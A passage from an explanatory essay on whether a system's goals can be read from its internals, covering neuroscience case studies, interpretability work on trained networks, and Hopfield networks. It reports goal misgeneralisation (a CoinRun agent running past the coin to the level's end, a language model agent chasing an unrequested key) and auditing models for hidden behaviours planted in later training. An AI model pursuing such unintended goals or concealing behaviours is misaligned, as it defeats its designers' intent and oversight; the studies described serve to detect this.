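Neuroscientists also look for cells that fire more for some stimuli than for others. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors' activity depended strongly on brightness, but none of the five they showed is directly involved in setting it. The likely reason is that the chip does different work at different stages of a game, and some stages look brighter. If a title screen is bright, for instance, every transistor that switches on often while the chip displays it will seem to be tuned to bright pixels.

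Studying many transistors together revealed not much more about how the chip works. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet treating them all as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch at once. Average activity in different regions of the chip had its own rhythms, much like activity in brain regions. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, though neuroscientists often treat such patterns as clues to how a brain works.

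Jonas and Kording used a method called Granger causality to map influences between regions of the chip. They drew an arrow from region X to region Y if X's past activity improved predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provided. Some arrows were right, such as those from the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and from the instruction decoder to the status bits, which record facts about the latest result. But the map for Donkey Kong linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and the map for Pitfall left out the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the chip couldn't have told the right arrows from the wrong ones.

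The most successful recording method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Two of these followed the two phases of the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of how the chip works, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. Without that list, an investigator would have seen the clock as one rhythm among many, and would have had to stop it to learn that the rest of the chip depends on it.

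The chip's wiring also partly revealed its function. A program that grouped transistors by their connections found one group that stores digital states and another that mostly inverts signals. Jonas and Kording are unimpressed because the chip has only one physical type of transistor, but the groups do have different jobs. Again, naming them took someone who knew about inverters.

### The wiring and the program

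The chip's wiring determines which instructions the processor can carry out, and a program stored in the game cartridge determines which ones it does carry out and in what order. The same chip design ran quite different software in the Apple I. No method could therefore have found Donkey Kong in the wiring alone. But the study can't show that low-level states leave out a programmable machine's task, because the states of its memory are low-level states too. An investigator who read the cartridge's contents and knew what each instruction does could reconstruct the whole game.

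Even the program could mislead someone looking for a goal. In Donkey Kong, the console records a score that the player tries to raise, and an investigator might mistake this score for an objective function that the console maximises. This experiment had no player, because the simulation was too slow to play and had no working controls.

Critics mostly objected to the comparison with brains. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski found the study provocative but misleading. In *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux says the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it does one thing at a time, whereas a brain does many at once. A method that fails on the chip might therefore work on a brain.

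Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from the chip to the brain. A handful of engineers designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also say that they used the standard methods naively, and that newer ones might do better. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small, it has no randomness, and they could record or damage any part of it. Some of the methods that did poorly under these conditions might still work well in a brain, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

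Their most useful caveat is that all three games use many of the chip's operations at once, so damage to any of them has much the same effect. If Jonas and Kording had made the chip repeat a single addition, lesions would have revealed the transistors involved in adding. But they would have needed to know that chips add in order to design that experiment.

### Recovering a function from a circuit list

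In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the inputs of small circuits directly and observing their outputs. An investigator would start with single transistors, then learn how logic gates work, then adders. With the wiring diagram, the investigator might eventually reach the engineers' description of the chip.

This would work well for a one-column binary adder, which has three inputs (a digit from each number and a carry from the previous column) and two outputs. For each of the eight input combinations, the outputs, read as a two-digit binary number, give the number of inputs that are 1. Someone with a complete list of the gates can work this out on paper. An adder for two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 17 inputs and 131,072 combinations, which the simulator could test in just over two minutes if each took one clock cycle.

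An adder also lacks one of the ambiguities that affect single gates. Swapping the voltages that count as 0 and 1 turns an AND gate into an OR gate, but a one-column adder remains an adder. When two of its three inputs are at 5 volts, its carry output is at 5 volts and its other output is at 0 volts. If 5 volts counts as 1, two inputs are 1 and the outputs read 10, which is binary for two. If 0 volts counts as 1, one input is 1 and the outputs read 01, which is one. The other input combinations work the same way, so larger circuits can have functions that don't depend on which voltage counts as 1.

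Identifying the adder leaves open what it is for, because the same adder adds or subtracts depending on the instruction, and the result may be a score, a position on the screen or an address in memory. To subtract 5 from 7, for example, a chip can flip all eight binary digits of 5, which gives 250, then add 250 and 1 to 7. The total is 258, and dropping the ninth binary digit leaves 2.

Dividing a large circuit into modules is also harder than testing a module once it is found. Engineers have made progress by using what they know about common designs. In 1999 Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes worked out the functions of ten circuits that had been published in 1985 as lists of gates and long used to test chip-design software. One, with 2,406 gates, multiplies two 16-digit binary numbers. Its adders form a regular grid, as in a standard multiplier, which suggested a function that the researchers could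 then check. In 2021 Alrahis and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on circuits with known functions could assign gates in unfamiliar lists to modules such as adders with nearly 99% accuracy.

These results are much better than anything Jonas and Kording got from recordings, and they show that a circuit list can be enough to find what a circuit computes. But both relied on comparing the circuit with a collection of human designs. No such collection exists for brains, and Benster points out that we don't know whether a brain divides into modules the way a processor does.

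### A robot steered by neurons

A method can also give an accurate result and still support the wrong explanation. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, describe a Lego robot that avoided obstacles using a network of cortical neurons grown in a dish. Every five seconds, a reading from the robot's two ultrasonic sensors triggered electrical stimulation of the network, at a different site for each sensor. An algorithm then used the order in which eight neurons first fired to identify the side with the nearer obstacle, and sent a command to the wheels. The robot steered without a mistake for 1,500 seconds.

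The robot's steering algorithm ignores the network's overall firing rate. Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist who suspects that the network represents obstacles by this rate, regardless of which neurons fire. To test the idea, they counted the spikes from about 60 neurons in 5-millisecond steps for a tenth of a second after each stimulus. A classifier trained on 80% of the data identified the correct eye in the rest with an accuracy of 0.9, so the neurophysiologist would wrongly conclude that the robot steers by firing rate.

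The classifier's remaining errors are a clue to whether the robot steered by this signal. The robot took about 300 readings in 1,500 seconds, so if it had relied on a signal that was right 90% of the time, it would have misjudged about 30 of them. A careful investigator could check whether the robot still turned the right way when the classifier was wrong. But brain recordings usually cover a small fraction of the cells, so most people would probably blame the errors on unrecorded cells. Marom and colleagues doubt that many physiologists look for another explanation once they have one that is 80–90% accurate.

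Shuffling the labels that tell the algorithm which neuron fired would settle the question in this case. The overall firing rate would stay the same, but the robot would start to make mistakes. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) makes a similar point about the long dispute over whether brains use the rate or the timing of spikes. Both may vary with the stimulus, so finding that one of them does is not enough to show which has a causal role.

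A reviewer of the robot paper similarly suggested that further experiments could rule out the weaker theory. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which has a single design principle, but said that an evolved system may have none, so different models would do best under different conditions. That is possible, but the robot can't be evidence for it because it does have such a principle.

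The mistake about firing rates also doesn't change the robot's goal. Under either explanation, the robot avoids obstacles, as anyone watching it can see. Nobody could have learned this from the neurons alone, because if someone swapped the wires to the two wheels, the same order of spikes would turn the robot towards the nearest obstacle, much as swapped leads made the thermostat heat a warm room.

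An analysis can easily find a quantity that a system doesn't use. In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, Elber-Dorozko describes her work with Yonatan Loewenstein on "action values", a learner's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Many studies had reported neurons that represent them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built a model that makes decisions without action values, and the standard analyses still found them in it. These analyses test whether activity is completely unrelated to a quantity, and activity in almost any process that turns the same inputs into similar choices will be related to it somehow.

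In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 small artificial networks to turn a number *x* into 2*x* + 2. A network could do this by doubling *x* and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. The researchers could read both intermediate results, 2*x* and *x* + 1, from every hidden layer, as expected, since each is a simple function of *x*. They therefore looked at how quickly the networks learnt new functions afterwards. A network that doubles first should find 4*x* + 2 easier to learn than 4*x* + 4, because only one step has to change, and a network that adds first should find 4*x* + 4 easier. They used this test to assign the first procedure to 13 networks and the second to 54, and left 33 unassigned. Nobody knows independently which procedure the networks used, if either, so the assignments are better read as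 predictions about learning than as discoveries about the networks' parts.

### Heart cells and running speed

*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) argues that neuroscientists are too quick to say that neurons "encode" whatever their firing varies with. *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), a reply to critics, returns to the example of heart cells, which produce electrical spikes, as neurons do, and fire faster when a person runs faster. An experimenter who recorded these cells while someone ran on a treadmill could estimate the runner's speed quite well, but hardly anyone would say that heart cells are for representing running speed.

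Two of Brette's critics, Schultz and Gava, answered that this analysis would be unreasonable because it picks the wrong variable. Brette replied that the question is how to tell which variables are the right ones. In the heart, we can tell because we know that each spike helps to make the muscle contract, which pumps blood. An artificial pacemaker that speeds up the heart doesn't make the patient run, and fear or a fever can raise the heart rate of someone lying in bed. An experimenter who had only recorded people on a treadmill wouldn't know any of this.

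The heart's activity correlates with running because muscles need more oxygen during exercise, and a heart that didn't speed up would supply too little. So the recording is a useful clue to the heart's function for someone who also knows about blood and oxygen. It misleads experimenters who assume that the variable they happened to change, here running, is what the cells are for.

Brette also warns that intervening on one part at a time can mislead. Suppose an office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Employees who arrive late can't park, and any one of them who starts arriving earlier will find a space. Observation and experiment both suggest that late arrival causes the problem, so the boss tells everyone to get up earlier. Two people will still have nowhere to park. Testing one employee at a time shows correctly what happens to that employee but is misleading about how the car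 park works, much as the lesions were misleading about how the chip works.

Elber-Dorozko thinks investigators need to consider a system's history as well. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The model fits some of the measurements, since both devices warm up when connected to electricity, but it misses that the bulb is designed to make light. Measuring more carefully might even reinforce the mistake, because an incandescent bulb turns most of its energy into heat.

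Elber-Dorozko applies the argument to a well-known result about vision. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues trained an artificial network to sort pictures into eight categories, such as animals, boats and faces. They used no brain data in training, but the network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, about twice as much as the models they compared it with. This is good evidence that the network and the cortex have something in common, but weaker evidence that the cortex is for sorting pictures, because a brain area that evolved to guide action in moving scenes might respond to pictures in similar ways. Elber-Dorozko accepts that a close enough match would be evidence about what the brain evolved to do, but she thinks the matches so far are rarely that close.

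### Owls and flies

Neuroscientists have nevertheless worked out what some circuits do. Elber-Dorozko gives the same two examples as Morrison and colleagues. One is the circuit that barn owls and some other birds use to locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could measure this delay with cells that fire most when signals from both ears arrive together. If the signal from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer to reach a cell than the signal from the right, that cell will respond best to a sound that reached the left ear 100 microseconds earlier. In a row of cells with different travel times, the cell that fires most would then indicate the sound's direction. Researchers later found such an arrangement in the nucleus laminaris, part of the bird brainstem.

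The researchers already knew from behaviour that owls can find prey by sound in the dark, and from physics that the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other depends on its direction. They also knew from Jeffress's model what to look for. Without this knowledge, a physiologist recording the same cell might have found only that it responds most strongly to a delay of 100 microseconds.

A good hypothesis can also make researchers see what they expect. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the ears, and for decades researchers thought that the main cells of a brain region called the lateral superior olive calculated this difference. Recordings seemed to confirm this, but as Brette recounts, Franken and colleagues found in 2018 that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. The main cells, which send signals on to other areas,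 fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side, so experimenters had missed them.

The other success is the fruit fly's sense of direction. A ring of cells in the middle of its brain has one active patch, which moves round the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Theorists had already described a network, called a ring attractor, that could work this way. In this network, nearby cells excite one another while the ring as a whole inhibits itself, so only one patch stays active, and signals about turning move it round. In 2017 Kim, Rouault and colleagues used light to create an active patch at a new position. The old patch disappeared and the new one remained, as the theory predicts.

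This test provides stronger evidence than a correlation between the patch and the fly's heading because the experimenters changed the circuit's state and checked what it did next. But the test depended on prior knowledge. The experimenters could see which way the fly was facing, and they had a theory that made a specific prediction and genetic tools for controlling the right cells.

In 2024 Mussells Pires and colleagues described another group of cells in the same part of the fly's brain, whose activity follows the direction a walking fly is trying to keep rather than the direction it is facing. When they activated some of these cells with light, the fly turned to walk in a corresponding direction. A third group receives signals from both these cells and the heading cells, and helps to steer the fly according to the difference between the two directions. This is very close to the comparator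 and reference value in a feedback loop, and it is probably as near as anyone has come to reading a represented goal from neurons. The recordings don't explain why a fly should want to keep walking in one direction, and to explain that a biologist would look at where flies live and what they gain by leaving.

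## What the insides of trained neural networks reveal about their goals

Artificial neural networks have two advantages over brains as test cases, which are that researchers can read every state in a network and that the people who trained it know what objective they used. A network consists of layers of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples or to earn more reward in a game.

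### A training record that fits two goals

Knowing the training objective isn't enough to tell what a network learnt to pursue. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The network earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

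The training record shows that the reward came from the coin, so the design goal is clear. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the record can't show which of them the network had learnt to pursue. Similarly, the frog's history doesn't show whether its goal is to catch flies or small, dark, moving things. The network's failure became rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, because reaching the coin and reaching the end then earned different rewards.

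Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. A formula that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the paths separate, was 82% accurate at predicting whether the network would reach the cheese.

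Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. One could also say that it has a single goal that gives weight to both nearby cheese and the corner. Its choices in these mazes seem to fit either description.

### Guessing the task from the weights

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives two reasons to doubt that a network's weights can show which goal it learnt. First, two systems can pursue the same goal with entirely different internal arrangements, so there may be no common sign of that goal to find. Second, a system's surroundings partly determine its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its internal states may not distinguish cheese from other yellow things, and it is searching for cheese only because of where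 it lives.

The mouse, like the torpedo that steers by equal loudness, is a good example of a represented goal that leaves something out. The argument about different arrangements seems weaker. It is a problem for anyone who wants one detector for every system, but an investigator can work out how a particular clock keeps time even though a sundial shares no parts with it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested their view by training up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of random points, but the clouds had different centres and spreads in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. Neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers may have been at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

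These tasks are goals only in a weak sense. A network that sorts points only labels them, without steering anything towards a target. The networks may also have shared an objective, to make few mistakes, and differed only in which points they had to sort. So the experiment tests whether weights reveal part of a network's design goal, and provides little evidence about represented goals or targets.

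Raw weights are also a difficult input for a classifier. In a network with a layer of hidden units between its input and output, a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 multiplies its input by 6, and so does one with weights of −2 and −3. If the starting weights are random, training should produce both versions about equally often, so each weight will average roughly zero across networks whatever the task, and a linear classifier can learn little from it. The hidden units can also be in any order, and ten units have 3.6 million possible orders. A non-linear classifier could in principle learn to ignore these differences in sign and order, but 1,000 examples may not be enough.

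Multiplying the weights through first would be fairer, as this reduces a linear network to a single dividing line. If one task needs a vertical line and the other a horizontal one, the networks would then be easy to tell apart. Feeding each network a few points from both tasks would also distinguish them. But if the same line separates both pairs of clouds, networks trained on different tasks may be identical, and then no method could tell them apart.

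### Recognising the learning rule

An earlier experiment of similar size answered a different question. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) asked what neuroscientists would have to measure to find out how a brain adjusts its synapses. They trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules (procedures for changing the weights). Two were standard in machine learning, and two were meant to be more plausible for a brain. During training they recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the average activation or the median weight.

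A classifier that combines many decision trees rarely mistook one rule for another when given these statistics, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It did nearly as well on types of network it had not seen. Activations and weights were about equally informative when the researchers measured every unit exactly. When they sampled fewer units and added noise, accuracy fell less with activations than with weights. The researchers suggest that recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced times during learning might be enough to identify the rule in a brain.

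The choice of input may partly explain this success. Shuffling a layer's units doesn't change its median weight, and some of the statistics used squares or absolute values, which ignore minus signs. Nayebi and colleagues also had measurements from throughout training, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers were given only finished networks.

A learning rule is a way of pursuing an objective, and the same rule can serve many objectives. Nayebi and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, including recognising objects in photographs and words in noisy recordings, and then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule whatever the task. The classifier did worst on networks trained for a very different kind of task from those in its own training data. This suggests that the task also affects the statistics the classifier uses, and that a classifier trained to identify the task might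 succeed.

### Decoding the goal square

Researchers can also look for a goal in a network's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time after writing out some reasoning.

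Before the reasoning began, a non-linear probe could identify what was in a square about 70% of the time, and 76% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe's accuracy on those grids was 39%. The non-linear probe labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on 15-by-15 grids. The activations therefore contain an approximate map of the grid. The map was harder to decode after the reasoning, when overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

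Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, random guessing is too easy to beat here, because routes across a grid often contain straight stretches. Guessing "move right" five times in a row would probably also succeed more often than random guessing.

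These results show that the activations contain information about the goal's location and the coming moves, but not that the model uses it in the form the probe finds. Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence of use by comparing the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 58% were right for the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many of the model's failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

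That is possible, but some agreement would occur by luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The real grid also accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. If the model steered by the decoded map, that map should account for more moves than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing only the most likely square discarded the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct.

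In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a run in which the goal or the model's position was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer at a time didn't change the chosen move in any of 456 trials. Doing it in all layers at once did change the move, if they replaced either the activations for the text of the grid or those just before the answer. But the first is close to showing the model the other grid, and the second is close to copying the answer, so these trials don't identify a particular signal that carries the goal.

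The probes also depended on the researchers already knowing the goal, since they trained the map probe on squares labelled "goal". In some grids they added a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17% of its runs, although they had not asked it to. They also found that 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. They discovered its tendency to go for the key by watching its behaviour, and could not have found it with a probe for walls, open squares and goals.

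### Moving the cheese inside the network

The maze network gives stronger evidence of use, because changing a small part of its activations was enough to redirect it. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 whose activations follow the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these activations with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the square where the paths separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

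They then set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is close to Flint's retargetability, in which a tiny change gives a system a new target and leaves it working. But the change worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese also redirected the network more reliably than changing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

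It is less clear that these channels contain a goal. A thermostat turns on the heat if someone raises the dial or holds ice against the sensor, but only the dial sets the target temperature. The cheese channels seem more like the sensor. They carry information about where the cheese is, and later parts of the network turn this into movement towards it.

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. They calculated the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese, and often behaved as if there were none. When they added it a second time, the network was no more drawn to the cheese. If the difference encoded how strongly the network pursues cheese, doubling it should probably have had some effect, but repeating the information that cheese is in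 a certain place would change nothing.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Other researchers have found and altered a network's plans. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learnt the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

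The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate if the researchers made the network wait before moving. To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the probes' patterns to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the one to take. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when random patterns of similar strength were added instead.

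| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans guide the network's moves, since changing one layer was enough here but had no effect in the language model. However, the researchers changed only how the network reached its goal. They counted a trial as a success only if the network still solved the level by getting the boxes onto their targets, so whatever makes it do that survived the change.

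That goal might take the form of a score that the network gives to each plan. Bush and colleagues saw the network start on a blocked route and replace it with a longer one, and took this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. But *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of the same type of network, reports searching for a representation of a plan's value and finding none. It concludes that the network doesn't produce several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of how the network stores and builds its plan.

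Researchers can therefore know a good deal about how a network plans without having found an objective in it, although the failed search doesn't prove that no score exists. If an optimiser must evaluate an explicit objective, it remains unclear whether this network is one. It may only have learnt to extend and repair routes in ways that tend to end with boxes on targets.

### Neurons with one job

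Researchers have had trouble saying even what the parts of large language models do. Many thought that a single neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts, like a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about 7% have two related functions. He describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" as well, a mixture that looks arbitrary without seeing how it developed.

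Cammarata calls the audits behind the 90% figure preliminary, and says the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is treated as a single thing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

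Other work supports part of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the artificial features researchers had devised to replace them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of only what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron, for example, fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. It contributes the same thing in both cases, making the model more likely to write "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper).

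That neuron shows why knowing what makes a part fire is not enough to know what the part does. Even knowing what it does wouldn't reveal the model's goal. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a text concerns the Titanic. A model trained to bring up the ship at every opportunity and a model trained never to mention it could both have such a neuron. The two models would differ in what their other parts do with the signal, just as a heater's sensor doesn't determine the temperature the heater maintains.

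Someone looking for a network's goal also has to work out what thousands of neurons do together, even if each has one clear job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons in a model and switched off the others. In the parts they tested, keeping about 8% of the neurons raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

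Comparing two versions of a model makes hidden behaviours easier to find. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied models that had acquired hidden behaviours in a later round of training, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original version. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours from the weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers had no earlier version of each network to compare, so they couldn't separate what training had changed from the network's random starting weights. The auditor could identify what the later training had changed, but only by using the original version, which is part of the model's history, as well as its mechanism.

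## How to tell a built-in goal from a self-organised target

A system's history can settle a question about its goal even when the system is tiny and an investigator knows every part of it. A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, is a set of connected units, each with the value +1 or −1, that works as a memory. Someone stores a pattern by setting the connection weights, and the network then returns to that pattern from similar ones. A stored pattern is a built-in target, but these networks also settle into patterns that nobody stored.

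### A target that nobody stored

Under the usual storage rule, the weight between two units is the product of their values in the pattern. Suppose three units store (+1, +1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 2 is +1, and the weight between unit 3 and each of the others is −1. The units update one at a time. Each multiplies the other units' values by the weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total, or keeps its value if the total is zero. If the network starts at (+1, +1, +1), unit 3's total is −2, so it switches to −1 and the network reaches the stored pattern.

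The network's energy is the negative of the sum of three products, each of which is a weight multiplied by the values of the two units it connects. An update never raises the energy.

| State | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern (+1, +1, −1) | −3 | Stays there |
| Its reverse (−1, −1, +1) | −3 | Stays there |
| Three states one unit away from the stored pattern | +1 | Stored pattern |
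| Three states one unit away from the reverse | +1 | Reverse |

The reverse pattern is an equally good target, although nobody stored it. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the reverse of any attractor in such a network is also an attractor, because switching every unit's sign leaves all the products unchanged. Storing the reverse would also have produced the same three weights, so nobody can tell from the weights, the energies or the update rule which of the two patterns was stored.

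The mechanism is more informative about mixtures. Suppose eight units store three patterns, and each unit has a different combination of values across the three. The weight between two units is now the sum, over the three patterns, of the product of their values. The network also settles into a mixture, a state in which each unit has the value that at least two of the patterns give it. This mixture has an energy of −12, while the stored patterns and their reverses have −20. An investigator who found all these attractors could reasonably guess that the shallower ones were by-products. According to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025), mixtures of an odd number of patterns are the most common attractors that nobody stored, and other storage rules can make them less of a problem.

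Telling attractors apart by their energies is harder in larger networks. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) used networks of 256 units. They chose 20 patterns, called prototypes, and trained each network on 100 distorted copies of every prototype, in which each unit had a 20% chance of being wrong. Although the networks were trained only on the copies, the prototypes usually became attractors and the copies usually did not. By a formula in the paper, 100 such copies strengthen a prototype as much as storing it directly 100 × (1 − 0.4)² = 36 times.

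They then trained a classifier to recognise prototypes from a sorted list of the units' energies. In a typical test it correctly identified 95.6% of the prototypes and 99.2% of the spurious states, which are attractors that are neither prototypes nor training examples. But spurious states were so much more common that the attractors it labelled as prototypes included 3,683 spurious states and only 2,869 real prototypes. The classifier had also learnt from other networks whose histories the researchers knew. No classifier of this kind could tell a pattern from its reverse, because the two have identical lists of energies.

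### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained a similar distinction with his young son's toy. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces his description of the toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking the cylinder moves the smallest balls inside it to the bottom. *From Toys to Games* adds that the balls differ in colour. If all the smallest balls are green, and no others are, the toy selects the green balls because they are small.

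According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that selection for a trait would require either a mind that chose it or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, a later version of the argument begins with the claim that selection can't favour one of two perfectly correlated traits without favouring the other.

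Fodor accepted that the toy selects for shape or size, because the way it works settles the matter. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature shouldn't settle it too. When farmers spray a field with DDT, the poison kills the insects that can't resist it, whatever other traits the survivors share. This seems a good answer to the claim that there is no fact about what selection favours. But discovering that fact requires examining the sieve or the spray, because examining a green ball won't reveal it.

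Some by-products come from the way a thing is put together. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin described the dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. A round dome resting on four rounded arches leaves four tapering triangular surfaces, which they called spandrels, between the arches. The mosaics on the spandrels at St Mark's fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the surfaces to display them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake. One of their examples was the human chin, which they thought resulted from the way two parts of the jaw grow.

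Daniel Dennett objected that builders can fill those corners in other ways, and that they may have chosen this shape because it suited mosaics. Whether a feature is an unavoidable by-product therefore depends on what the alternatives were. The reversed pattern is a spandrel of the three-unit network only while each unit responds solely to the other two. Giving unit 1 a small constant push towards +1 would lower the energy of the stored pattern and raise the energy of its reverse.

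### Numbers that cluster

A much-discussed computer experiment looked for targets that nobody had written into a program. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used sorting as a simple model of how an embryo's parts get into the right order. Normally, one program sorts a whole row of numbers. They instead made each of 100 numbers a "cell" that moved itself by one of three rules:

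- A bubble cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
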